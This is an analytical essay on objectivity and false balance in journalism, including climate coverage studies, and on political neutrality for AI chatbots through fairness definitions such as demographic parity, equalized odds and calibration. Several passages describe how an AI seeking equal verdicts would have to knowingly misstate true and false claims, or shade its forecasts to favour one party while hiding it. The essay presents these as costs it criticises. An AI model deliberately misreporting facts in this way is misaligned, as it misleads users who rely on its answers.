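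Jay Rosen, a press critic at New York University, describes objectivity as "a form of persuasion" in which journalists tell us, in effect, that they have no point of view and are only reporting how things are. He calls this the "view from nowhere" and objects to it. His argument assumes that every reporter has a point of view and that readers need to know what it is to judge the account. If both assumptions are true, a journalist who claims to have no point of view gains authority by saying something false and makes it harder for readers to correct for the view she has.

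Joseph Kahn, the executive editor of the New York Times, accepts the first premise, although he also says nobody can be both an activist and a Times journalist. He told Downie and Heyward that journalists who pretend to be blank slates seem less than forthcoming. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it decided not to train Claude to say it had no political opinions. But a reporter, like a judge, can decline to say how she votes without claiming to have no politics. Rosen's argument counts against reticence only to the extent that readers mistake reticence for neutrality.

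Lowery criticized editors' assumptions about their readers in *A Reckoning Over Objectivity, Led by Black Journalists*, a New York Times essay from June 2020, during the protests over the death of George Floyd. To write neutrally, a journalist has to imagine a reader who would find the wording neutral. In most American newsrooms the people imagining that reader have been white, and Lowery argues that they assumed the reader was white too and adjusted the news to avoid offending him. His later essay gives examples from newspapers, which have written "racially charged" when they meant racist and "officer-involved shooting" when the police had shot somebody.

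An audit of The Philadelphia Inquirer found something similar. The paper commissioned it from Temple University after an outcry over the headline "Buildings Matter, Too", which it ran on a 2020 story about the protests. The auditors concluded that the paper's sourcing and editing favoured an imagined reader who was "older, whiter, wealthier, and more suburban". The audit can't establish what all newspapers do, but it shows that people can identify a paper's imagined reader from its articles.

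Lowery says he endorses objectivity "as properly defined". He wants newspapers to promise accuracy, a diligent search for views the reporter is inclined to reject, and equally hard questions for people the reporter agrees with. He wants them to stop promising that their reporters will never show a personal bias. In 2023 he added that people should judge a journalist's impartiality only by the published work.

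### Balance in climate coverage

The standard example of false balance, presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one, comes from news about global warming. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) found 3,543 news stories on the subject from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers (the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the Washington Post and the New York Times). They read a sample of 636, of which 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming.

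In 53 percent of those 340 stories, the reporter gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35 percent included both views but emphasised the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the science. Six percent emphasised doubts, and the remaining 6 percent presented only the human contribution.

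Boykoff and Boykoff blame the routine of quoting both sides rather than partisanship. Reporters follow this routine partly because they lack the time and expertise to check scientific claims. A reader of the balanced stories would have had little idea how the reporter voted. The reporters may even have been impartial by Gert's definition, if they would have given the same space to a minority view that helped the other side, but their readers still got a false picture of what scientists thought.

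The routine of giving equal space to competing claims also gave outsiders a way to influence the news, because it made promoting a rival claim worth paying for. In 1988 and 1989 most stories emphasised the human contribution to global warming. From 1990 balanced coverage became the norm, as a small group of sceptics became prominent and government officials overtook scientists as the most quoted sources. In 1998 somebody leaked a plan by oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups to recruit sympathetic scientists and train them in public relations. The planners budgeted $600,000 for media relations and intended to measure their success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

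The study's other main result is weaker. Of 367 stories about what to do, 78 percent gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. Boykoff and Boykoff count this as bias too, because scientists had called for immediate and mandatory action. *Boykoff revisited* (Inkstain, 2008), a blog post, objects that this confuses scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. The objection is sound, because climate scientists can say how much warming to expect from a given amount of carbon dioxide, but whether to impose legal limits also depends on how much people should give up now for the sake of later generations.

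The 53 percent includes some balanced stories from the early 1990s that were less misleading than similar stories from 2002. Boykoff and Boykoff took the scientific consensus mainly from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject. The panel's first report, in 1990, said the warming observed so far could be largely natural. The panel did not find a "discernible" human influence until its second report.

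Newspaper coverage of climate change has improved a great deal since the study, though people still cite it as evidence of how newspapers cover the subject now. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers or pairs of sister papers in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Of the 2,662 articles that discussed the causes of climate change, 90 percent represented the science accurately, about 6 percent gave false balance, and 4 percent denied climate change or played down the human contribution. Accuracy was significantly lower at some historically conservative titles, including Canada's National Post and Britain's Daily Mail.

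The two studies are not directly comparable, since McAllister and colleagues studied different newspapers and included letters and editorials. But the fall from 53 percent to 6 percent is probably too large for these differences to explain. McAllister and colleagues review earlier research that found the decline starting in American papers around 2005, though other studies found that false balance persisted in some places. One reported that three American newspapers gave press releases opposing climate action about twice as much coverage as those supporting it. Counting how often articles describe the causes of climate change correctly would not detect this kind of bias.

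Newspapers could correct this mistake without changing their rules on reporters' private politics. Kahn told Downie and Heyward that when the evidence is good enough, the Times should say plainly that a statement is false, and he still forbids his reporters to be activists. (Wikipedia's rule of due weight, which gives a view space according to its support in reliable sources, is another way to avoid false balance.)

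### A defence of objectivity and a divided profession

Martin Baron, who edited the Washington Post from 2013 to 2021, defended objectivity in a March 2023 speech that became the essay *We want objective judges and doctors. Why not journalists too?* He makes the same case in a book published that year, excerpted as *The Case for Objective, Investigative, and Local Journalism* (Baron, 2024). He agrees with Lippmann that journalists have biases like everyone else, and he rejects false balance as firmly as objectivity's critics do. For him, objectivity means keeping an open mind, using a rigorous method, listening generously, and then telling the public "directly and fearlessly" what the reporting has established.

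Baron's best argument is a comparison with other professions. Judges, police officers, doctors and bank managers all have opinions and prejudices, and when prejudice affects their work, we ask them to be more objective. Nobody proposes that a bank give up on objectivity because its loan officers have discriminated against Black applicants. By the same reasoning, if newspapers ignored the experience of Black readers, they didn't look at the world with an open mind, and the remedy is for them to be more objective.

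The New Republic's *The Blind Spots in Marty Baron's Case for Objectivity* replies that Baron defends ideals his critics never attacked. They object to what newsrooms do in the name of objectivity, and hardly anyone wants reporters to be less willing to listen. The criticism is fair, but it also means that Baron and Lowery agree on most of the method. They differ more over how newsrooms have applied it, and Lowery particularly objects to editors who police what reporters say outside their articles. Baron's comparison with doctors doesn't support such policing. Patients want a doctor to read a scan without prejudice, and they can trust her to do so even if her car has a party sticker.

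Downie and Heyward found that news leaders also disagreed about the word "objectivity". Kathleen Carroll, a former executive editor of the Associated Press, had not used it since the early 1970s because she thought it stood for the outlook of educated and fairly wealthy white men. Emilio Garcia-Ruiz, editor of the San Francisco Chronicle, said "Objectivity has got to go" and described this as the consensus among younger journalists. Stephen Engelberg of ProPublica, an investigative reporting nonprofit, said he didn't know what the word meant. Kahn still wanted the journalistic process to be objective. Sally Buzbee, then editor of the Washington Post, had dropped the word as a "political football", but she considered advocacy in newsrooms a real problem and denied that it was mainly a matter of age. Downie and Heyward selected the people they spoke to, so their interviews don't show how many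 journalists hold each view.

Downie and Heyward recommend giving up "objectivity" in favour of accuracy, truth, diverse newsrooms and openness about how journalists work. But they would stop most reporters from expressing opinions on controversial issues, because they think such opinions make the public doubt a newsroom's fairness. Lowery, by contrast, keeps the word "objectivity" but rejects the restriction on expressing opinions.

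### Telling readers instead

Journalists who think that hiding their views misleads readers can disclose them. LAist, a nonprofit news site in Los Angeles, states in its published list of values that systemic racism exists and that we face a climate emergency. Readers who know a newsroom's views can in theory take them into account, but they may just stop trusting the newsroom.

DuBosar, Hmielowski and Rasul (2025) tested this in three experiments in *In Diversity We Trust?*, which Petrova (2025) describes in *A newsroom’s political makeup affects public trust, study finds*. Participants read a short description of a news outlet, and some also saw a graphic showing its journalists' politics. In the first experiment, the staff were evenly balanced, mostly liberal or mostly conservative, and a control group learned nothing about their politics. The second experiment used party affiliation and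 added a newsroom made up mostly of independents. The third repeated this with an invented outlet, in case people had been reacting to the real one's name.

In all three, people trusted a balanced newsroom and one whose politics were undisclosed about equally, and trusted newsrooms dominated by one party less. Democrats and Republicans distrusted a newsroom dominated by the other side, but they did not trust one dominated by their own side any more than a balanced one. A newsroom dominated by one party would therefore lose trust among the other party's supporters by disclosing its politics and gain none among its own, while a balanced newsroom would gain no trust by disclosing.

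This gives editors a strong practical reason to keep quiet, but it doesn't show that the public is better off. If most of a newsroom's staff support one party and this affects its coverage, readers who trust it because they don't know are trusting it too much. The participants also had no articles to read, so they had little else to go on. Columbia Journalism Review's *Summary behavioral study of expectation in political media* describes another experiment, which asked people about a story from an outlet called either "The American Progressive" or "The Patriot". Whatever the participants' own politics, the two groups did not differ on whether the sources were credible or the story believable. The names only hint at a political side, but the result suggests a label may matter less once readers have a story to judge.

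Journalists can also disclose their methods. Nieman Lab reports on experiments that added boxes to articles from USA Today and the Tennessean, a Nashville newspaper. A box explaining how the journalists had worked on the story made readers think better of the news organisation, and the effect did not depend on the readers' political ideology. Another box, added to an article against gun control, pointed readers to an article in favour of it. The results for that box were inconclusive, and the researchers did not recommend using it.

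*Bolstering trust by letting them know who we are* (2026) examines the biographies that New York Times journalists publish to help win trust, and finds that the journalists mostly disclose things presumed to be "safe". An outlet that chooses what to reveal in order to look trustworthy is still managing its appearance.

### From a newsroom to a chatbot

Several of these lessons apply to AI. A developer that wants neutral answers has to imagine a reader who would find them neutral, and may imagine someone much like its own staff. A company that fears lawsuits or hostile politicians can defend itself by pointing to a both-sides format, as Tuchman's reporters pointed to their quotations. Organised groups can try to shift a chatbot's answers by publishing more material on one side.

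Rules about appearances are harder to apply to a chatbot. They mostly limit what journalists do outside their articles, such as posting on social media or marching in the street, so a newspaper can enforce them without changing its coverage. A chatbot only produces answers, so Anthropic's trait has to apply to those. They are the equivalent of the articles, where reporters' efforts to avoid taking sides produced false balance. The nearest equivalent of a newspaper's social media policy is a rule against volunteering opinions, which doesn't affect factual answers.

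Journalists also have private views to hide, but whether a language model has any is disputed. Some people think that it has something like beliefs, while others see only tendencies to produce certain kinds of text. Rosen's objection depends little on who is right, because a model that claims to have no point of view will mislead its users if its answers lean consistently to one side.

Disclosure is harder for a model than for a reporter, who knows how she votes and can tell her readers. A model's account of its own politics may not match its answers, as with the Gemma and Qwen models. Its developer could instead publish measurements of the model's answers and describe how it was trained. That is closer to explaining a method than to disclosing an opinion, and the newspaper experiments give some reason to think readers would respond well.

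The other large difference is how much choice people have. Lowery compares the news to a mosaic to which each journalist adds tiles, so he can accept reporters with strong, visible commitments as long as there are many of them and they differ. Readers who dislike LAist's values can go elsewhere, and an editor can hire people who disagree with one another. Chatbot users have less variety, since American readers saw a left-wing slant in most of the major models. The case for keeping opinions to oneself is therefore stronger for a chatbot than for a reporter, but false balance is also more dangerous. In the 1990s, someone who read a misleadingly balanced story about global warming could find a better one in another newspaper, but people who ask the same chatbot about everything may never see another account.

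## What undetectability costs when one side is wrong more often

When a chatbot treats true and false claims alike, its users get less accurate answers. For yes-or-no verdicts, we can calculate the minimum loss of accuracy. The calculation comes from research on fair classifiers, which mostly concerns race or sex in decisions about loans, jobs or bail.

The best-known dispute in that field is about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict which defendants will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both races. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both were right.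 Within two years, 51 percent of the black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants had reoffended. That difference causes most of the conflict between the two findings, and one political side's claims can likewise be wrong more often than the other's.

### Three definitions of fairness

Suppose a country has two parties, the Golds and the Purples, and people ask an AI whether the parties' claims are true. Let A be the party that makes a claim. Let Y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let Ŷ be 1 if the AI calls it true and 0 if the AI calls it false. A party's *base rate* is the share of its claims that are true. Researchers would then define fairness between the parties in one of these ways:

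- *Demographic parity*: the AI calls the same share of each party's claims true. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = Gold) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = Purple).
- *Equalized odds*: the AI accepts true claims at the same rate whichever party makes them, and does the same with false claims. In symbols, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = Gold, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = Purple, Y = y), both for y = 1 and for y = 0.
- *Calibration*: this applies when the AI gives a probability S instead of a verdict. Of each party's claims that the AI rates 70 percent likely, 70 percent are true, and so on for every other figure. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = s for both parties.

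Demographic parity is what the undetectability standard requires when the observer doesn't know which claims are true. She can still count verdicts. If the AI calls 80 percent of Gold claims true and 60 percent of Purple ones, she will guess that it is on the Golds' side, and only equal shares leave her with nothing to go on. (The AI might still give itself away by its wording.)

An examiner can check parity without knowing which claims are true, which she would need to know to check equalized odds. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this practical advantage as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted parity.

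### The price of equal verdicts

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove how much accuracy parity costs. Write p for a party's base rate, q for the share of its claims that the AI calls true, and e for the share that the AI gets wrong. If the AI satisfies demographic parity, then

e(Gold) + e(Purple) ≥ |p(Gold) − p(Purple)|.

The two error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates. The proof is short:

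1. Take the Gold claims alone. Each true claim that the AI rejects lowers q, and each false claim that it accepts raises q by the same amount. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in q, but both count towards e. So q can't be further from p than e, which means that e ≥ |p − q|.
2. The same holds for the Purple claims.
3. Under parity, q is the same number for both parties. The distance from p(Gold) to q plus the distance from q to p(Purple) can't be less than the distance from p(Gold) to p(Purple), because a detour is never shorter than the direct route.
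4. The two error rates are at least as large as those two distances, so together they are at least as large as the gap between the base rates.

Suppose that 80 percent of Gold claims and 60 percent of Purple claims are true. If an AI calls the same share q of each party's claims true, its error rates for the two parties add up to at least 20 percentage points, so it misjudges at least 10 percent of one party's claims. The table gives the smallest possible errors for several values of q.

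| Share of each party's claims called true | Gold claims misjudged | Purple claims misjudged | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 40 points |
| 60% | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| 70% | 10% | 10% | 20 points |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 20 points |
| 100% | 20% | 40% | 60 points |

An AI that calls 70 percent of each party's claims true can make as few errors as the bound allows. Out of 100 claims from each party, it would reject 10 true Gold claims and accept 10 false Purple ones. To make so few errors, it has to know which claims are true, because it must accept only true Gold claims and reject only false Purple ones. If it chose the 70 percent at random, it would misjudge 38 percent of Gold claims and 46 percent of Purple ones. So satisfying parity with the fewest errors requires the AI to know the truth about all 200 claims and misstate it for 20 of them, which is incompatible with honesty.

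The same result holds whichever party is more accurate. If the Purples' base rate were 80 percent and the Golds' 60, the bound would still be 20 points, and the AI would reject true Purple claims and accept false Gold ones. The theorem doesn't identify the less accurate side in a real country, but it shows that parity works against the more accurate side, which cannot protect itself. If the Purples start lying more and their base rate falls to 40 percent, the least sum of errors doubles to 40 points. Although the Golds have done nothing differently, an AI that splits the difference must now reject 20 true Gold claims.

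A developer might settle for an AI that calls nearly equal shares of each party's claims true. Zhao and Gordon show that each point of difference between the shares lowers the minimum sum of the AI's error rates by one point, so if it calls 72.5 percent of Gold claims and 67.5 percent of Purple claims true, its error rates must still add up to at least 15 points. An observer using the usual statistical test needs about 1,300 verdicts on each party to have an 80 percent chance of noticing a 5-point difference, compared with about 80 for a 20-point difference. But a small lean only delays detection, so the AI would mislead its users and observers would still find out before long which side it favors.

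Hedging doesn't prevent these errors either, because the proof also works for an AI that gives probabilities, if its error on a claim is the distance between the probability and the truth. The AI can avoid them by staying silent, since the theorem covers only the claims it judges. Suppose it judges every claim except 25 of the Purples' 40 false ones. It then calls 80 percent of each party's judged claims true without making an error, but those 25 false claims go uncorrected.

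Zhao and Gordon also tested programs that predicted from the 1994 US census whether people earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31 percent of men and 11 percent of women earned that much, a gap about as wide as the one between the Golds and the Purples. They used adversarial training, as Edwards and Storkey had for a similar task. Without it, the program's predictions for men and women differed by 18.9 points, and its error rates for the two groups added up to 27.5 points. Strong adversarial training cut the difference to 3.2 points and raised the total error only to 29.5. The strongest setting cut the difference to 2.8 but raised the total error to 36.

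The first of these reductions probably lowered accuracy only slightly because the program already made so many errors. Their total exceeded the theorem's minimum before training began, so training could shift errors from one group to the other without adding many new ones. An AI that is nearly always right has no such errors to shift, so it can move towards parity almost entirely by making new mistakes. The better chatbots get at judging facts, the more accuracy they lose by hiding which party's claims are true more often.

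Parity doesn't ensure that the AI treats a party well, even when the AI sacrifices accuracy to achieve it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes an organisation that meets its quota for a group by picking unqualified members, so it can justify discriminating against the group later. An AI could similarly accept the Purples' silliest claims and reject their soundest ones, which would make them look foolish without changing the share of their claims it called true.

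### Undetectable to someone who knows the facts

If the observer knows which claims are true, she expects an honest AI to call 80 percent of Gold claims and 60 percent of Purple ones true, so she can't infer its side from the difference. The AI would reveal a side only if it treated equally true or equally false claims differently, for instance by accepting more of the Purples' falsehoods than of the Golds'.

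This suggests a weaker standard, *conditional undetectability*, under which an observer who already knows the facts should learn nothing more about the AI's side from its answer. For verdicts on claims, this means that among true claims, and likewise among false ones, the AI's verdict doesn't depend on which party made the claim. In symbols, the verdict Ŷ is independent of the party A given the claim's truth Y. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines equalized odds this way.

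A perfectly accurate AI always meets this standard, because its verdict on a claim is the truth, which the observer already knew. Hardt and his colleagues designed equalized odds partly to allow a perfect predictor, which demographic parity rules out whenever base rates differ. An AI can therefore say that humans are warming the planet and still meet the standard, because an observer who knows the science will realise that an honest conservative AI would say the same.

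The difference also matters for AIs that make mistakes. Suppose the AI that calls 70 percent of each party's claims true and an AI that satisfies equalized odds each judge 100 claims from each party. The second AI accepts 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, whichever party makes them.

| | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| True Gold claims rejected | 10 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
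| False Gold claims accepted | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| True Purple claims rejected | 0 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| False Purple claims accepted | 10 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| All errors | 20 of 200 | 20 of 200 |

Both AIs misjudge 10 percent of each party's claims, so comparing their accuracy would show no difference. But every error made by the AI in the parity column helps the Purples. An observer who only counts verdicts would judge this AI neutral, but not the other one, which called 74 percent of Gold claims and 58 percent of Purple claims true.

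A developer can't satisfy both observers. Let t be the share of true claims that an AI accepts and f the share of false ones. Under equalized odds, these are the same for both parties, and the shares it calls true then differ by

(p(Gold) − p(Purple)) × (t − f).

If the base rates differ, this is zero only when t = f, meaning the AI accepts false claims as readily as true ones. Bargh and his colleagues also conclude that only a random classifier can satisfy both conditions when base rates differ. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) extends this result from verdicts to scores of any kind.

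Conditional undetectability permits accuracy but doesn't require it. An AI that called every claim true would pass the test, and so would one that answered by coin toss. A developer has to require accuracy separately, but the two requirements no longer conflict.

### Somebody has to settle the facts

An examiner can check conditional undetectability only if she knows which claims are true, and chatbots are not yet a safe source for that. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on more than 6,000 claims from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. It recommends caution in using commercial chatbots to check political facts, though the models did well when given a curated database of fact-checks. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared the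 ratings of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with PolitiFact's. At the researchers' chosen cut-off, the model recognised 92 percent of the false or mostly false claims but only 52 percent of the true or mostly true ones. The full-sized model recognised 66 percent of the latter.

A judge like this can make a flawless AI look partisan, even if the judge treats both parties alike. Suppose GPT-5.4 mini marks the Golds' and Purples' claims with those error rates, and an examiner takes its marks as the truth. Many of the claims it marks false are true, and the flawless AI rightly accepts them. The Golds make more true claims, so this happens more often with theirs. The AI therefore accepts 67 percent of the Golds' claims that were marked false and 44 percent of the Purples'. The examiner would conclude that the AI favours the Golds. A better judge would reduce this distortion, but only a perfect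 one would remove it.

The fact-checkers who supply the labels may also be biased. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that if errors in the labels are biased towards one group, a classifier that looks fair by those labels has unequal odds by the correct ones. A party that thinks the fact-checkers are against it therefore has a serious reason to prefer demographic parity. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) finds that parity stays robust when the labels are biased, while other fairness conditions generally do not. This robustness is the best argument for parity, and a good one when the labels are very bad. But parity is robust because it does not depend on whether each claim is true, so it protects both a party that lies and one that the fact-checkers have wronged.

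A less drastic option is for the examiner to work out how wrong the labels would have to be to change her conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does this for COMPAS, whose records show who was arrested again, not who committed another crime. At the cut-off studied, no pattern of mislabelling at noise levels of up to 0.2 could have made the error rates equal. An examiner of chatbots could likewise report that an AI would look partisan even if the fact-checkers had wrongly ruled against one party in, say, a tenth of their verdicts.

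She also has to choose the claims. Only 9 percent of the 2,159 PolitiFact claims in the GPT-5.4 mini comparison were true or mostly true. Fact-checkers pick claims that sound doubtful, so this figure is weak evidence of how often politicians tell the truth. If the Purples' false claims are harder to judge than the Golds', an impartial AI will accept more of them and violate equalized odds. Hardt and his colleagues prove more generally that situations we would judge quite differently can produce exactly the same statistics about groups, verdicts and truth. By Gert's definition, impartiality depends on why the AI accepted the claims, which can't be determined from error rates alone.

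A value claim such as "Abortion should be legal" has no agreed true label, so an examiner can't calculate error rates for it. Someone who knows all the relevant facts still doesn't know what the AI will say, and its verdict would tell her something about its side. On such questions, conditional undetectability therefore amounts to the original standard, and the theorem gives no reason to object to that standard because there is no accuracy to lose. Many political questions mix facts and values. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs would disappear and partly on how to weigh those jobs against higher pay for everyone else. An AI could give its best estimate of the job losses and leave the weighing to the user.

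### What an imperfect judge can't do

Even with perfect labels, an AI that makes mistakes will be open to some complaint of unfairness. The AI in the right-hand column of the table above, which satisfies equalized odds, rejected 26 Gold claims, 8 of which were true, and 42 Purple claims, 6 of which were true. So it is mistaken 31 percent of the time when it tells the Golds they are wrong, but only 14 percent of the time when it tells the Purples they are. The Golds will think this unfair, and it is unfair in one reasonable sense.

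Chouldechova gives the formula behind such conflicts. If p is a group's base rate, then

false acceptance rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × (1 − false rejection rate),

where V is the share of accepted claims that are really true. A developer might want the word "true" to be equally reliable for both parties, with V at 95 percent, and might also want the AI to reject the same 10 percent of each party's true claims. The formula then fixes the rest. The AI must accept 19 percent of the Golds' false claims and 7 percent of the Purples'. Northpointe had defended COMPAS by pointing to the equal reliability of its high-risk labels, and ProPublica had attacked it for its unequal error rates. With base rates of 51 and 39 percent, an imperfect program could not have satisfied both.

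Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for probabilities. They ask for calibration within each group, the same average score for true cases in both groups, and the same average score for false cases in both groups. A predictor can meet all three conditions only if it is perfect or the base rates are equal. To see why, let m₁ be the average probability that an AI gives to true claims and m₀ the average it gives to false ones. Calibration makes a party's average probability equal to its base rate, so p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, which rearranges to

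p / (1 − p) = m₀ / (1 − m₁).

The right-hand side is the same for both parties, so their base rates must be too. The only exception is when m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0, in which case the AI is never wrong.

Weakening calibration does not help much. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, find that equalized odds conflicts even with the weaker requirement that the groups' average scores differ by as much as their base rates do. Smola and Smola show that no finite checklist of such conditions can certify a system as fair, because two groups can match on every item and still differ in some way the list omits.

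In practice the conflict is often mild. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to meeting conditions that no model can meet exactly. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that error rates and reliability can both be equal when people adjust their behaviour to the rule used to judge them. In politics, that would require politicians to become more careful because they expect chatbots to correct them.

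Greater accuracy also eases the conflict between equalized odds and calibration. If the AI accepted 99 percent of true claims and 1 percent of false ones, its rejections would be mistaken about 4 percent of the time for the Golds and 1.5 percent for the Purples, a gap few people would notice. *Polistemics* (2026), which scores AI answers about German parties against a list of criteria, fits this pattern. The models' scores for the parties all lay between 94 and 99 percent when the information was good, but the gaps grew when it was missing, vague or contradictory. The conflict with demographic parity remains, however, because even the AI that is right 99 percent of the time calls 79 percent of Gold claims and 60 percent of Purple ones true.

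### Indistinguishable from what?

The undetectability standard compares an AI's liberal version with its conservative version. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, use the same ideas from cryptography to compare predictions with reality. In their example, a medical board audits a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving for five years. The board receives patients' files with an outcome attached to each. The outcomes are either what really happened or the results of a random draw using the program's own probabilities, so that a patient with a 70 percent chance survives in 70 percent of draws. The program passes if, for every observer in a specified class,

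|P(observer answers yes to a real case) − P(observer answers yes to a simulated case)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number that the examiner chooses.

An examiner could test an AI's political forecasts by asking an observer to tell its simulated policy results from the real ones. If the AI shades its employment forecasts in the Purples' favour, the simulated results of Purple policies will look better than the real ones, and the observer can tell them apart. To pass, the AI has to make its forecasts more accurate. An AI that shades its forecasts to hide which side it favours fails for the same reason.

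Dwork and her colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. The board may see only the outcomes, see the program's predictions for the same patients as well, test the program on new cases, or read its code. They prove, under widely held assumptions about computation, that a board can run much stronger tests if it can submit its own cases to the program. They conclude that auditors of the risk scores used in courts should have at least that much access, and the same argument applies to auditors of chatbots.

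A program can pass and still be wrong if its errors are too subtle for the specified class of observers to detect. Gopalan and Hu (2025) explain in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that calibration is a test of this kind, in which the observer sees only the predicted probability and the outcome. A forecaster who always gives the average passes it. If 80 percent of Gold claims and 60 percent of Purple claims are true, an AI could give every claim its party's average and be perfectly calibrated for both parties, even though it bases its ratings only on the speaker's party. We can prevent this by also requiring calibration within many smaller groups, such as each party's claims about crime or about taxes. If only half of the Golds' claims about crime are true, an AI that rates them all at 80 percent will then fail.

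Most of this work concerns yes-or-no outcomes. *Defensive Generation* (2026) extends it to outcomes with many possible values, which is closer to what a chatbot produces. But the test always needs an outcome to compare with, so it can't settle questions such as whether abortion should be legal, which no future event will answer.

Rewarding a model for being indistinguishable can make it more or less accurate, depending on the target. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (October 2026), researchers rewarded a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, whenever a much stronger one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, identified the small model's answers as its own. The small model never saw a correct answer during training, but it improved by 5.4 to 13 percentage points on tests of common sense, mathematics, programming and database queries, because the stronger model was more likely to identify correct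 answers as its own. Under demographic parity, by contrast, a model would have to get facts wrong whenever base rates differ. But a model that learns to pass for its teacher may also pick up the teacher's political slant.

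## Accuracy first, and the facts that are read as partisan

An AI that doesn't have to hide its politics can say what the evidence supports and let observers conclude what they like. Under this accuracy-first standard, an answer is good if it is true and as confident as the evidence warrants, whether or not a reader can guess a side from it.

One advantage of the standard is that it stays the same when the parties change their positions. If Republicans and Democrats swapped positions on nuclear power tomorrow, an AI trained to hide its side might have to change its answers, but an accurate one would not. The standard also gives politicians a better incentive than demographic parity does, because a party that wants a chatbot to call more of its claims true has to make more true claims.

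xAI uses the language of this standard more freely than other developers. Elon Musk says that its chatbot, Grok, is committed to being "maximally truth-seeking" and to "political neutrality", according to The Decoder. In a City Journal essay, a researcher whose studies found that chatbots lean left also calls purely truth-seeking AI the ideal. But he doubts that anyone can mandate neutrality, because people who disagree about values also disagree about what is neutral.

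### One unwelcome answer for each side

Suppose someone asks an accuracy-first AI whether humans are the main cause of recent global warming. It answers that humans caused essentially all of the roughly 1.1°C of warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s. Many American conservatives will dislike this answer. The AI should be less certain about how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause, for which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. It should not add that governments must ban petrol cars, since that doesn't follow from the evidence alone.

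Someone else asks whether nuclear power kills more people than coal per unit of electricity. Common estimates are about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and 0.03 for nuclear power, so the AI says no. This time the answer will displease more of the American left.

Opponents of nuclear power may object that its death rate depends on disputed estimates of deaths from Chernobyl, but the AI can check whether the dispute affects the comparison with coal. The world's reactors have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours. If the accident eventually killed 60,000 people, far more than United Nations agencies expect, it would add about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, and coal would still be about forty times deadlier.

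An observer who reads both answers gets one clue in each direction. But an accurate AI doesn't have to give each side an equal number of unwelcome answers, and a developer who kept such a tally would be returning to demographic parity. The two answers are more useful for checking whether the AI applies the same standards to both questions. An AI that relied on the main scientific assessments for warming, but treated a campaign group's highest estimate for Chernobyl as equally good evidence, would be holding one side's argument to a lower standard.

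### The American government's two principles

The US government has adopted a version of the standard for the AI it buys, along with a demand for neutrality. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

*Truth-seeking* requires models to answer factual questions truthfully. They must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

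*Ideological neutrality* requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can easily find out about them.

The order gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Accuracy and neutrality are both reasons for a model not to make such changes.

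In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, explained how to apply the order. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), tells agencies to write both principles into their contracts. Suppliers must provide at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and performs, user guidance, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may also ask for the model's standing instructions and the results of bias tests, such as those using paired prompts on political subjects. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets suppliers evaluate themselves.

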